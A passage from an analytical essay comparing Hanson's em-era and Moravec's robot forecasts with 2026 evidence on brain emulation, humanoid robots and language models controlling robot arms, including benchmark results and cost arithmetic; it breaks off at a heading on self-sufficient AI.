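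At the rate researchers estimate, AI would cover 25 to 50 per cent of the distance to human ability in a century. This fits the assumption in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) that other AI will be less than halfway there when ems arrive. But the estimate is based on researchers' impressions of their own fields, and it assumes that AI will progress over the next century at the same rate as in the last 20 years.

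### Desk jobs and robot bodies

Most ems would do no physical work. Hanson guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of today's jobs are desk jobs, and he expected ems to do such jobs in virtual offices. Other ems would assemble or clean things in robot bodies "with sizes and shapes matched to their tasks", as he told Gizmodo. An em could change bodies between jobs, and these needn't look human, since people already learn to treat the machines they operate as extensions of themselves.

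One of Hanson's examples is an em plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each day when he is ready for work. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day, so the plumber remembers 20 years of two-hour working days. Together the copies do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day, enough to keep about 83 robot bodies busy around the clock.

The em economy looks like an age of mind if we count jobs, but more like an age of robots if we measure what it produces. Hanson expected most of the economy's effort to go into the computer hardware, energy, cooling, buildings and communication lines that ems need to exist. Somebody has to make and install these, even if most of the people planning the work sit at virtual desks.

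The two kinds of work might not start together, either. In 1994 Hanson expected the first uploads to have crude fingers, eyes or ears, which would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. He added in a footnote that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. His account therefore includes an early stage in which minds come first, lasting until somebody built good bodies.

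### How fast the ems would run

The cost of running an em, a copied human mind, is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson thinks a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human. Much faster ems would notice signal delays even when talking to others nearby, while much slower ones would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

Speed also affects the body. Human reaction time, about a tenth of a second, roughly matches the quickest movements of human limbs, and shorter limbs can move faster. Hanson's figures for body size and for how far apart ems can meet without noticing a delay follow from two simple rules:

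height = 1.8 metres ÷ speed

distance = 300,000 km per second × 0.1 seconds ÷ (2 × speed)

The distance rule divides by two because the signal has to travel there and back.

| Speed compared with a human | Natural height | Greatest distance for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m | 15,000 km |
| 16 | 11 cm | 940 km |
| 260 | 7 mm | 58 km |
| 1,000 | 1.8 mm | 15 km |

In 1994 Hanson calculated that the 7-millimetre body could hold its own brain if engineers could build computers out of molecular machinery. The brain would use about 16 watts, so the body would glow in air or have to live underwater to keep cool.

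A worker that size could assemble tiny parts but couldn't carry a brick. Hanson suggested that some uploads would keep their brains in one place and operate bodies remotely, which would let a fast mind control a large machine. But an upload that thought a thousand times faster than its crane could move would spend nearly all its time waiting for the crane. In his talk, Hanson assigned slow jobs such as truck driving to uploads that run slowly. Thinking would therefore speed up much more than heavy physical work, even though the same kind of mind did both.

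### An era of a year or two

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks to a month, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. He bases this estimate on how long factories now take to duplicate their own mass and on how much growth sped up at earlier turning points in history. The era would last only a year or two. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, that would feel like one or two thousand years, and a one-month doubling would feel like about 83 years.

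A doubling time of one month is much shorter than the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar estimated from factory output and robot earnings. A two-year era of monthly doublings contains 24 doublings. If each doubling took a year, the era would last 24 years, about a human generation.

According to Hanson's 1994 article, the era of copied human minds, or ems, ends when AI reaches human level at a competitive price, or when people understand brains well enough to redesign them, perhaps by merging copies. He found it particularly hard to forecast anything after that. Until then, the age of robots and the age of mind overlap almost completely, since both begin with the ems.

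### Wiley's timeline

*Robots and Mind Uploading* (Wiley, 2001) forecast dates for robots, AI and uploading, and put uploading last. Wiley expected affordable robot vacuum cleaners by 2010, and by 2020 a household robot that could tidy a room, find and wash the laundry and mow the lawn. Factories would have no human workers by 2030. By 2040 robots would do every job, including upper management, and people would live on dividends and plug calculators into their brains. He allowed for an error of 20 per cent of the time between 2001 and each forecast date, so the 2040 forecast could be off by about eight years.

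In the 2050 entry of his timeline, he discussed whether versatile AI or uploading would come first, and chose AI because he thought it was easier. This doesn't fit very well with his prediction that robots would be able to run companies by 2040, because such robots would already have versatile AI. He expected that by 2100 human minds would run entirely on machines and nonliving matter would become computing machinery.

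Wiley also doubted that scanning and copying would be the usual route. Like Kurzweil, he expected people to add more and more computer parts to their brains long before anyone could scan a brain well enough to copy it. He has since added a disclaimer that his views have changed, so his forecast may now differ from the one in the essay.

Two of the obstacles he described would also affect ems. Robots of the time had heavy batteries that lasted about ten minutes, and their motors were far less efficient than muscle. A copied brain would give a robot human skill, but the robot would still need better batteries and motors.

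### If AI comes first

The most serious objection to Hanson's forecast is that AI may reach human level before anyone can copy a brain. In that case his em era can't begin, because human-level AI, which he expected to end it, would already exist. *The Age of Em* considers faster progress in AI only briefly, as a variation on the main scenario. AI has since advanced much faster than the researchers he asked led him to expect, which removes his main reason for putting ems first.

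Hanson seems to have kept his long timelines. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". In *AI #170*, thezvi quotes him comparing language models to research assistants who sit beside him all the time, make decent first attempts and can't be trusted on their own. This is consistent with the view that AI is still far from replacing people. But few professors ever had such an assistant, and language models now provide one without any need to scan a brain.

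He put the odds of the forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. A forecast with hundreds of details can get the order of events right and still be wrong somewhere, so we can infer little about the order from these odds.

Another objection is that partial knowledge of the brain may be enough to build brain-like AI before anyone can copy a brain faithfully. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recommends brain models partly as a way to study nature's solutions, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". An engineer who learned how the visual cortex recognises objects could use the same method in a robot without copying anyone's brain.

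Hanson answers that copying a brain requires understanding only its small units. People could have excellent models of cells and still not know how the whole brain is organised, so they would have no design to borrow. This is possible, but researchers are unlikely to work that way. They check their models by stimulating or silencing particular neurons and watching how the rest of the circuit responds, which also teaches them what circuits are for.

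The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that the difference between ems and other AI would be modest in practice, because employers would choose to copy "robot-like humans". Hanson also expects strong selection, but for people who are smart, hard-working and often married and religious. Even if Caplan is right about their characters, docile copies would still differ from other AI in the way that matters here, because they would have human hands-on skills from the start, whereas engineers have to teach other AI how to handle objects.

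AI could also make emulation arrive sooner. Software already traces neurons through brain images, work that used to take people an enormous amount of time. If AI gets good enough to complete the remaining steps, copied minds might arrive soon afterwards, in an economy where AI already runs the robots. The LessWrong writer djbinder, as summarised by Pulse Augur, thinks copied minds would be unlikely to compete with AI on cost.

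### The largest brains mapped and simulated

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or know that it didn't.

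| Animal | Largest wiring map | Largest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system of 302 neurons, in about ten animals | Whole worm, with a body and basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord, about 166,700 neurons | Brain of 139,255 neurons, with a body |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Nearly 10 million neurons of cortex |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 16,000 neurons | 86 billion neurons |

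Simulations of the worm and the fly use real wiring maps, but those of the mouse and the human are far larger than the available maps, so researchers have to infer or guess most of the connections.

The fly is the most advanced case. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration, released by the company Eon Systems in March 2026, in which a copy of a fly's wiring controls a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But the connections in the copy never change, so the simulated fly can't form memories. This would be a serious defect in an em, because Hanson's economy depends on training one worker and copying the result, and a worker that can't form memories can't be trained.

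The human simulation resembles a real brain much less than its size suggests. According to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University in 2024 used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, with connections estimated from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. A typical em in Hanson's forecast would have accurate wiring and run 120,000 times faster than this simulation.

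More recent projects have the same problem. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes the mouse simulation, which has 26 billion synapses and runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that a German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network of 20 billion neurons, the size of the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that a simulation the size of a brain isn't the same as a simulation of the brain.

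The obstacle to copying a brain is increasingly a lack of data, although computers for mammal-sized brains still need more memory and faster connections between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that working out what a neuron does from its structure is an unsolved problem. Most wiring maps also omit the molecules that determine how strongly cells affect one another. In Hanson's terms, scanning is progressing but the cell models are far behind.

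Brain scanning has become much cheaper. The first roundworm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. An Asimov Press essay estimates that new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million, or about $1.40 each, which would bring a human brain down to about $120 billion. Human neurons are larger and more complicated, so the real price would probably be higher. According to the essay, a human emulation is likely within a few decades.

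Some projects have a different goal from Hanson's. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A digital twin of a particular person has to be updated as the living brain changes. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* covers a review that describes measuring that brain as a bigger barrier than computing power. An em needs only one scan, which can destroy the brain, so repeated measurement is less of a problem for Hanson's approach. Building the models still requires measurements of living cells.

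### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Most were AI researchers and policy experts, digital minds researchers, or philosophers and other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The definition covers ems and any other AI that has such experiences.

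The median respondent gave digital minds a 20 per cent chance of existing by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The median estimate that the first would be a machine-learning system was 50 per cent, compared with only 15 per cent for a brain simulation and 20 per cent for no digital mind ever existing. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely of the three types to be capable of experience in principle, at 88 per cent, but expected them to arrive late. Their reasons included the difficulty of scanning, the disappointing record of large brain-simulation projects and the much greater investment in machine learning.

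Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. The seven forecasters gave a median of 15 per cent for 2040, compared with 50 per cent among the AI experts.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that digital minds would come before general AI was 27.5 per cent. Many answered close to zero, and another group clustered around 50 per cent. Caviola and Saad think this may partly reflect confidence that general AI is coming soon, rather than a belief that digital minds must come later.

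The survey defined general AI as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Many of those tasks are physical, and one reason respondents gave for expecting digital minds first was that general AI, unlike a digital mind, would need a robot body. Any respondent who took the definition literally and still put general AI first was forecasting capable robots before conscious machines, which is close to Moravec's order.

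## What AI and robots have done so far, and what holds robots back

In 1993, Moravec forecast that robots would do simple chores before 2010 but would not reason until the 2030s. If machines need bodies before they can think, events should have followed roughly this order.

### How Moravec's forecasts turned out

As of 2026, nobody sells a universal robot. The Chinese company X Square Robot tested something like one in November 2026, when it gave its control model 312 tasks on real robots without extra training for any of them. The model completed 55.1 per cent, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). That is a good research result, since the tasks included using tools and handling unfamiliar objects, but few people would accept that failure rate in a household robot.

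The products that Moravec expected to precede the universal robot did better. In 2000 he counted only about ten thousand mobile robots at work worldwide, and the companies that made them were struggling or had closed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robotic units, though most have limited autonomy, and that cleaning and mowing robots are a $10 billion market. Moravec was therefore right about the early products, industrial vehicles and vacuum cleaners, but progress slowed when robots needed arms.

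Moravec expected the robots of the 2010s to learn on the job from the results of their own actions. Today's robots learn mostly before they start work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains the usual method. Someone guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times by remote control, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot runs the finished model. This resembles Moravec's first generation of robots more than his second.

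Moravec expected the robots of the 2020s to rehearse tasks in simulation, but this too happens mainly on developers' computers. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used one of its language models to generate thousands of simulations from a single real scene. Robots already follow instructions in ordinary language, which Moravec did not expect until his fourth generation, in the 2030s, and they learned to do so before mastering the simple chores he expected of the first.

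His commercial forecast was the clearest miss. In 1993 he thought learning robots might become the largest industry on Earth, and in 2000 he thought robotics could begin to overtake information technology once universal robots appeared. Rivière and Denain put the market for industrial robots at about $40 billion and for warehouse robots at $10 to $15 billion. Cleaners and mowers bring the total to at most $65 billion. Microsoft alone planned about $170 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

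| Forecast | Expected date | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal robots | By 2010 | None on sale |
| Robotics begins to overtake information technology | From about 2010 | Far behind |
| Robots that learn on the job | 2010–2020 | Most learn on large computers before starting work |
| Robots that rehearse in simulation | 2020–2030 | Developers' computers do most of the rehearsing |
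| Factory supercomputer with 100 million MIPS | 2025 | One AI chip has comparable or greater power |
| Superhuman reasoning programs | About 2033 | Arrived early in mathematics |

### Comparing a chip with 100 million MIPS

The factory supercomputer in the table would carry out 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia gives the peak speed of its H100, an AI chip from 2022, as about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

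989 trillion ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 10

By this measure, a single chip had ten times the power of Moravec's supercomputer three years before his date. Newer chips are faster, and a large data centre contains many thousands of them.

The units differ slightly, though. MIPS counts general-purpose instructions, which may fetch a number, compare two values or jump to another part of the program. The H100's figure counts multiplications and additions of short numbers in a fixed pattern, and real programs seldom use all of the chip's circuits at once. The H100's peak on ordinary 32-bit numbers is about 67 trillion operations a second, two-thirds of Moravec's figure.

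The comparison is still reasonable for Moravec's purpose, because he based his estimate of the brain on image-processing programs, which consist largely of repetitive arithmetic, and in 1993 he stated it in arithmetic operations a second. Depending on the kind of arithmetic, one chip is either a little slower than his supercomputer or ten times as fast. A data centre is far faster, so his hardware forecast was too cautious.

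Data centres with far more computing power than Moravec thought a brain needed now control robots, but the robots still can't load a dishwasher reliably. By his own test, this counts against his belief that the software would follow once the hardware was powerful enough, at least for physical skills. It isn't decisive, because robots are still improving quickly and their developers may need more time.

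### Reasoning without a body

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Moravec had expected superhuman reasoning programs by about 2033, so in mathematics they arrived several years early.

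The programs did this without needing robots, so the claim that machine thought needs a body first is wrong for mathematics.

Moravec could reply that his claim was only about understanding physical things, not mathematics. But language models rarely make mistakes like prescribing an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because they have trained on many descriptions and pictures of bicycles.

People with bodies produced those descriptions and pictures, so one can say that machine thought did depend on bodies, though human ones. Moravec's point that knowledge of the physical world has to come from somewhere is still sensible, but his order of events doesn't hold, because robots didn't have to collect that knowledge first.

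Robots have mostly gained this knowledge from programs, the reverse of what Moravec expected. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks starts from a large pretrained model, and that several of these models were built on earlier ones trained on images and text.

### Robots at work in 2026

The most successful autonomous robots are those that move around without picking anything up. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. California barred them from freeways in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure and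 one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, six years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the record doesn't fit a simple rule that minds come first and robots follow. Yet robots still can't clear a kitchen, even though AI can now do original mathematics.

Rivière and Denain found the same division in other kinds of work. Robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Robots that handle objects are used commercially mostly for simple tasks in surroundings that hardly change. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area without people. Furniture assembly is still in early research. In the closest demonstration, the robot positions wooden planks and a person drives in all the screws.

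The record since Moravec described his paradox suggests that getting around is much easier for robots than handling things, although the paradox treats perceiving and moving as one hard problem. A robot in a kitchen has to touch things in the right way, while a driverless car mostly has to avoid contact.

Manufacturers can already build humanoid bodies quickly. Some Chinese factories assemble one every ten minutes, according to Exame. A factory that kept up this pace day and night would make

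6 per hour × 24 hours × 365 days = 52,560 a year

which is more than three times the 16,000 or so that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world in 2025. These numbers measure how many humanoids exist, however, and a humanoid in a laboratory or a showroom doesn't do much physical work.

Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, in what DeepMind calls a pilot. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. If that is the rate for each bracket, a tray of ten would be filled correctly about two times in three (0.96^10 = 0.66), so someone would have to check the trays.

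The history of driverless cars suggests that the last few per cent of a task can take a long time to automate. Carnegie Mellon's experimental car managed more than 95 per cent of its 1995 trip by itself, but the public couldn't ride in a driverless taxi until 25 years later. Automating the handling of parts in a factory should take less time, because a misplaced bracket is less dangerous than a driving error and engineers can rearrange the factory to suit the robot.

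Robots have almost caught up with people at sorting parcels. In May 2026 the American company Figure AI matched its Figure 03 robots against a human intern for ten hours. The intern sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots 12,734, a difference of 1.5 per cent (Choi, 2026, *Silicon Valley test pits human against robot*). The intern took breaks for water, a meal and the toilet, while another robot took over whenever one had to recharge. In an earlier demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker. Figure AI chose the task and livestreamed the contest itself, but few roboticists would have expected even that result in 2024.

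Robots also don't have to be as fast as people to be useful. Rivière and Denain estimate that they are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot that is five times slower but works 20 hours a day does as much as a person in four hours, which may be worth paying for if the robot is cheap. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining.

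### Language models in control of a humanoid

Moravec expected that by 2025 factory supercomputers would turn a goal into a control program for a robot. Language models can now attempt this, and *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measures how well they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, gave nine models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks. Keeping only the notes and code it had written, it then made ten scored attempts at each task in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and task details.

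OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. On every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, and most models usually played a whole melody on a toy piano. Nearly all of them failed at housework. In 90 attempts, the nine models together put five dishes in the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

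Astra's 61 successes were spread unevenly across the ten tasks. It succeeded every time at walking, playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, which accounts for 40 of them. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

The test was easier than real work in some respects. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced, and that the robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving. The models had particular trouble with grasping. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile.

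All nine models controlled the same robot body, and their average scores, with credit for partial success, ranged from 29 to 71 out of 100. Better models evidently get more out of the same robot. But this test alone doesn't show whether the laundry was too hard for the models or for the robot's hands. To find out, a person would have to try the laundry by controlling the robot directly.

### A person in control of the same arm

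*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) made that comparison with a simpler task and a real robot arm. The arm used a two-jaw gripper to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People operated it by remote control in 396 trials, and four publicly available robot-control models operated it in the rest. The best model was about seven times slower per item than the people.

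That figure includes failures as well as slow movements. Arkhangelskiy averaged the time per item, capped at four minutes, and counted an item the robot lost for good as four minutes. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds per item, while a model takes 30 seconds on each of nine items and loses the tenth. The model's average is (9 × 30 + 240) ÷ 10 = 51 seconds, so it takes about five times as long as the person overall, but only three times as long when it succeeds.

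The human operators used the same arm and gripper as the models, so weak motors or clumsy fingers can't explain the difference. Unless the operators had a much better view than the robot's cameras, the models' control must be at fault. This is the most direct evidence that robots' minds hold them back. However, it covers only tasks that a two-jaw gripper can do, and the models were specialised robot controllers, not the strongest language models.

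### How the connection between model and robot matters

In July 2026, four researchers working with Anthropic tested language models on several kinds of robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results depended heavily on how they connected the model to the robot. When a model chose each movement of a simulated arm itself, it completed at most 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

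The models did much better when they supervised a program that engineers had already trained to walk or grasp. But with the arm, the trained program usually did better on its own. The best language models helped only with tasks that the program couldn't do alone.

Part of the difficulty was speed. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models took two and a half to five seconds to issue each one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation between commands, so their figures show the best these models could have done with unlimited time.

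OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model, Astra, that September, and roboticists soon found it could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, from Understanding Robots, describes it slicing cucumbers and painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Astra briefly topped RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models designed for robots.

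However, the ranking depended on the mix of tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra excelled at tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with tasks that need precision, while the best specialised models had the opposite strengths. A few more precision tasks in the benchmark might have put another model first.

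Another benchmark, RoboColiseum, had a similar result in October. Four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to the best specialised model at handling objects, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly. When the testers added a one-sentence hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands, which showed that the robot's hands were good enough for the job.

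Engineers can also improve results without changing the model or the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New software let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of four minutes. The cost of an attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Four minutes is still very slow for this task, but much of the original delay came from the control software.

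*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra worked from camera images and directed the arms itself, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a hard object-selection task, against 30 per cent for conventional robot software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at an easier task. Toropov's employer, Toloka, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data for training AI, but the gap between the two uses of the same model is large.

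A robot's body still affects how many jobs AI can finish. Robots' Last Exam, a test from November 2026, used 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and offices. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of the jobs with grippers that floated freely in the air. None of the nine models finished any when using a simulated robot that had arms and joints of limited reach, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

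Long jobs are also hard because mistakes accumulate. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks (57.5 per cent), each started from a prepared position. If a job consisted of five such tasks, each with that chance of success, Fable 5.2 would finish it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.575^5). Small improvements in reliability would therefore greatly increase the amount of useful work a robot can do.

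### The case that bodies and data are the limit

Rodney Brooks, who helped describe Moravec's paradox in the 1980s, doubts that language models will solve these problems. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him from an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that companies were training robots on videos of people's hands, and that these videos don't record what the hands feel.

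A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while robot hands advertised for their sensitivity have 17 or 94 sensors, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. Robot hands are also often weak. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but an advanced five-fingered robot hand could hold only 4 kilograms. Electric motors also work badly at very small sizes, which is a problem when several must fit into a finger.

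Robots lack data, too. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that the text and images used to train large models amount to about 100,000 years of human experience. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Someone reading 200 words a minute without a break would need

10 trillion words ÷ 200 words per minute = 50 billion minutes ≈ 95,000 years

to get through ten trillion words. Nobody has recorded anything like that much robot work. A fleet of 10,000 robots would take ten years to do so, even if they never stopped. A fleet of a million would take about five weeks, but few customers will buy a million robots before the robots are useful.

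Inference Magazine argues that even very capable AI couldn't overcome these limits quickly, because engineers have to build a new robot hand from real materials and test it. They may be able to use a simulation to decide where to put the sensors in an artificial skin, but they still have to test whether the skin survives a month of hard use. With better AI, they would need fewer prototypes, but they would still need some.

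This is a strong argument that robots won't be able to do every human job soon after AI surpasses human thought. It explains robots' current failures less well, because loading a dishwasher doesn't require a hand that can lift 20 kilograms or feel differences of a few nanometres.

### The reply that better minds can make do

The roboticist in the Scientific American interview designed challenges that he thought would need force sensing, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both tasks using cameras and simple grippers, by training its robots on more demonstrations. He admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do.

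The company also needed surprisingly little data, collecting less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of these challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, because its models had already learned a good deal from other tasks. But the robots succeeded only about 52 per cent of the time on average, and nobody has shown that the robot with the key could open a different lock. Cameras can evidently replace touch in a particular task, but it isn't clear they can do so reliably or in general.

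Simulation may supply some of the missing data. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained models entirely in simulation and then used them on real robots. This works best for things that a computer can simulate accurately, and soft or slippery objects are among the hardest to simulate.

A reader of the Inference Magazine article objected more generally that people can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so AI that had surpassed human intelligence should be able to do the same. Robotics would then be no harder than remote control. The reader recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table.

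This reply is convincing for any job that a person can do by controlling the robot remotely, and Arkhangelskiy's results show that there is plenty of room for improvement before such jobs run out. The reply doesn't address jobs that nobody can do by remote control because the operator can't feel what the robot is touching. Brooks and Inference Magazine are probably right that those jobs require better robot hands.

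Better hands alone won't be enough, either. In July 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a robot with five-fingered hands could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screw one in only 36 per cent of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The hand could clearly grip and turn a bulb. The difficult part is lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel, so the failures could come from poor control, poor touch or both. Meanwhile, a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers picked up and placed ordinary objects 74 per cent of the time.

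DeepMind's next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. The company reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models had improved greatly within a few weeks of extra training. Nobody can redesign a robot's hand and put it into production that fast. For at least the next few years, better control seems likely to add more to what robots can do than better hardware.

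### Whether steering a robot means sequence or overlap

The robots companies have deployed are the best evidence of which work machines have already taken over. Among them, driving and moving goods are well ahead of general handling of objects. Better evidence about what will happen next comes from tests that keep a robot's body the same and change only the AI controlling it, or only the connection between the two. If control is the main limit, capable robots should follow soon after better AI, but if hands and touch are the limit, machines could do most of the thinking for a long time while people still do much of the physical work.

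Robots steered by language models are evidence that the age of mind starts before the age of robots. Astra could write software and solve mathematical problems before anyone connected it to a robot arm, and it learned to do both without a robot. But the model must run whenever such a robot works, so the two ages would overlap for as long as robots worked this way.

Phillip Isola of MIT expects AI agents to use any robot that someone connects to the internet, much as they already use software. In *Robot-Use Agents*, he acknowledges that these agents are slow and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but he suspects that engineers can solve both problems. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, because Astra reacts too slowly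 to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Robots would still need a small model of their own in case the connection failed.

If Zhang is right, the same system could prove a theorem and load a dishwasher, and an advance in machine thought would reach every connected robot at once. Robots will instead depend partly on small models that improve separately, and could fall years behind those in data centres, if Shen is right.

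## How timelines decide whether the ages overlap

If machine minds come first, two delays determine how long they will depend on people for physical work. The first, the robotics lag, is the time between cognitive automation and the first robots that can do most manual jobs. It depends mainly on what engineers and AI can work out. The second, the scale-up, is the time between those first robots and robots in large numbers, and it depends on factories, materials and repairs.

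### How faster AI can widen or close the gap

Suppose machines can do most office work by 2040, capable robots arrive in 2045, and by 2058 there are enough of them to do most physical work. Now suppose AI advances faster and machines can do most office work by 2030. If robots still need better hands and batteries, and engineers can't develop these any sooner, capable robots still arrive in 2045 and the robotics lag grows from five years to fifteen. But if robots mainly need better control, capable ones might arrive in 2032, which would shrink the lag to two years.

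A forecast of fast AI progress therefore doesn't tell us whether the ages will overlap soon. We also need to know what is delaying robots. If robots can learn most manual jobs without much general intelligence, they could even arrive before machines can do most office work, as Moravec expected.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues for a lag of almost zero, because an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. This is true if "every" is meant literally, since controlling a robot from a distance is a remote job. But a system could do nearly all office work and still be bad at controlling robots.

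The scale-up could also begin before the robotics lag is over. Manufacturers already sell humanoids that can do little useful work, and if they keep going, millions of robots could already be built when good control software arrives. Epoch AI calculated that there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031 if recent production trends simply continued. It doubts the trend will hold, because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, and those uses won't require 75 million.

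### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

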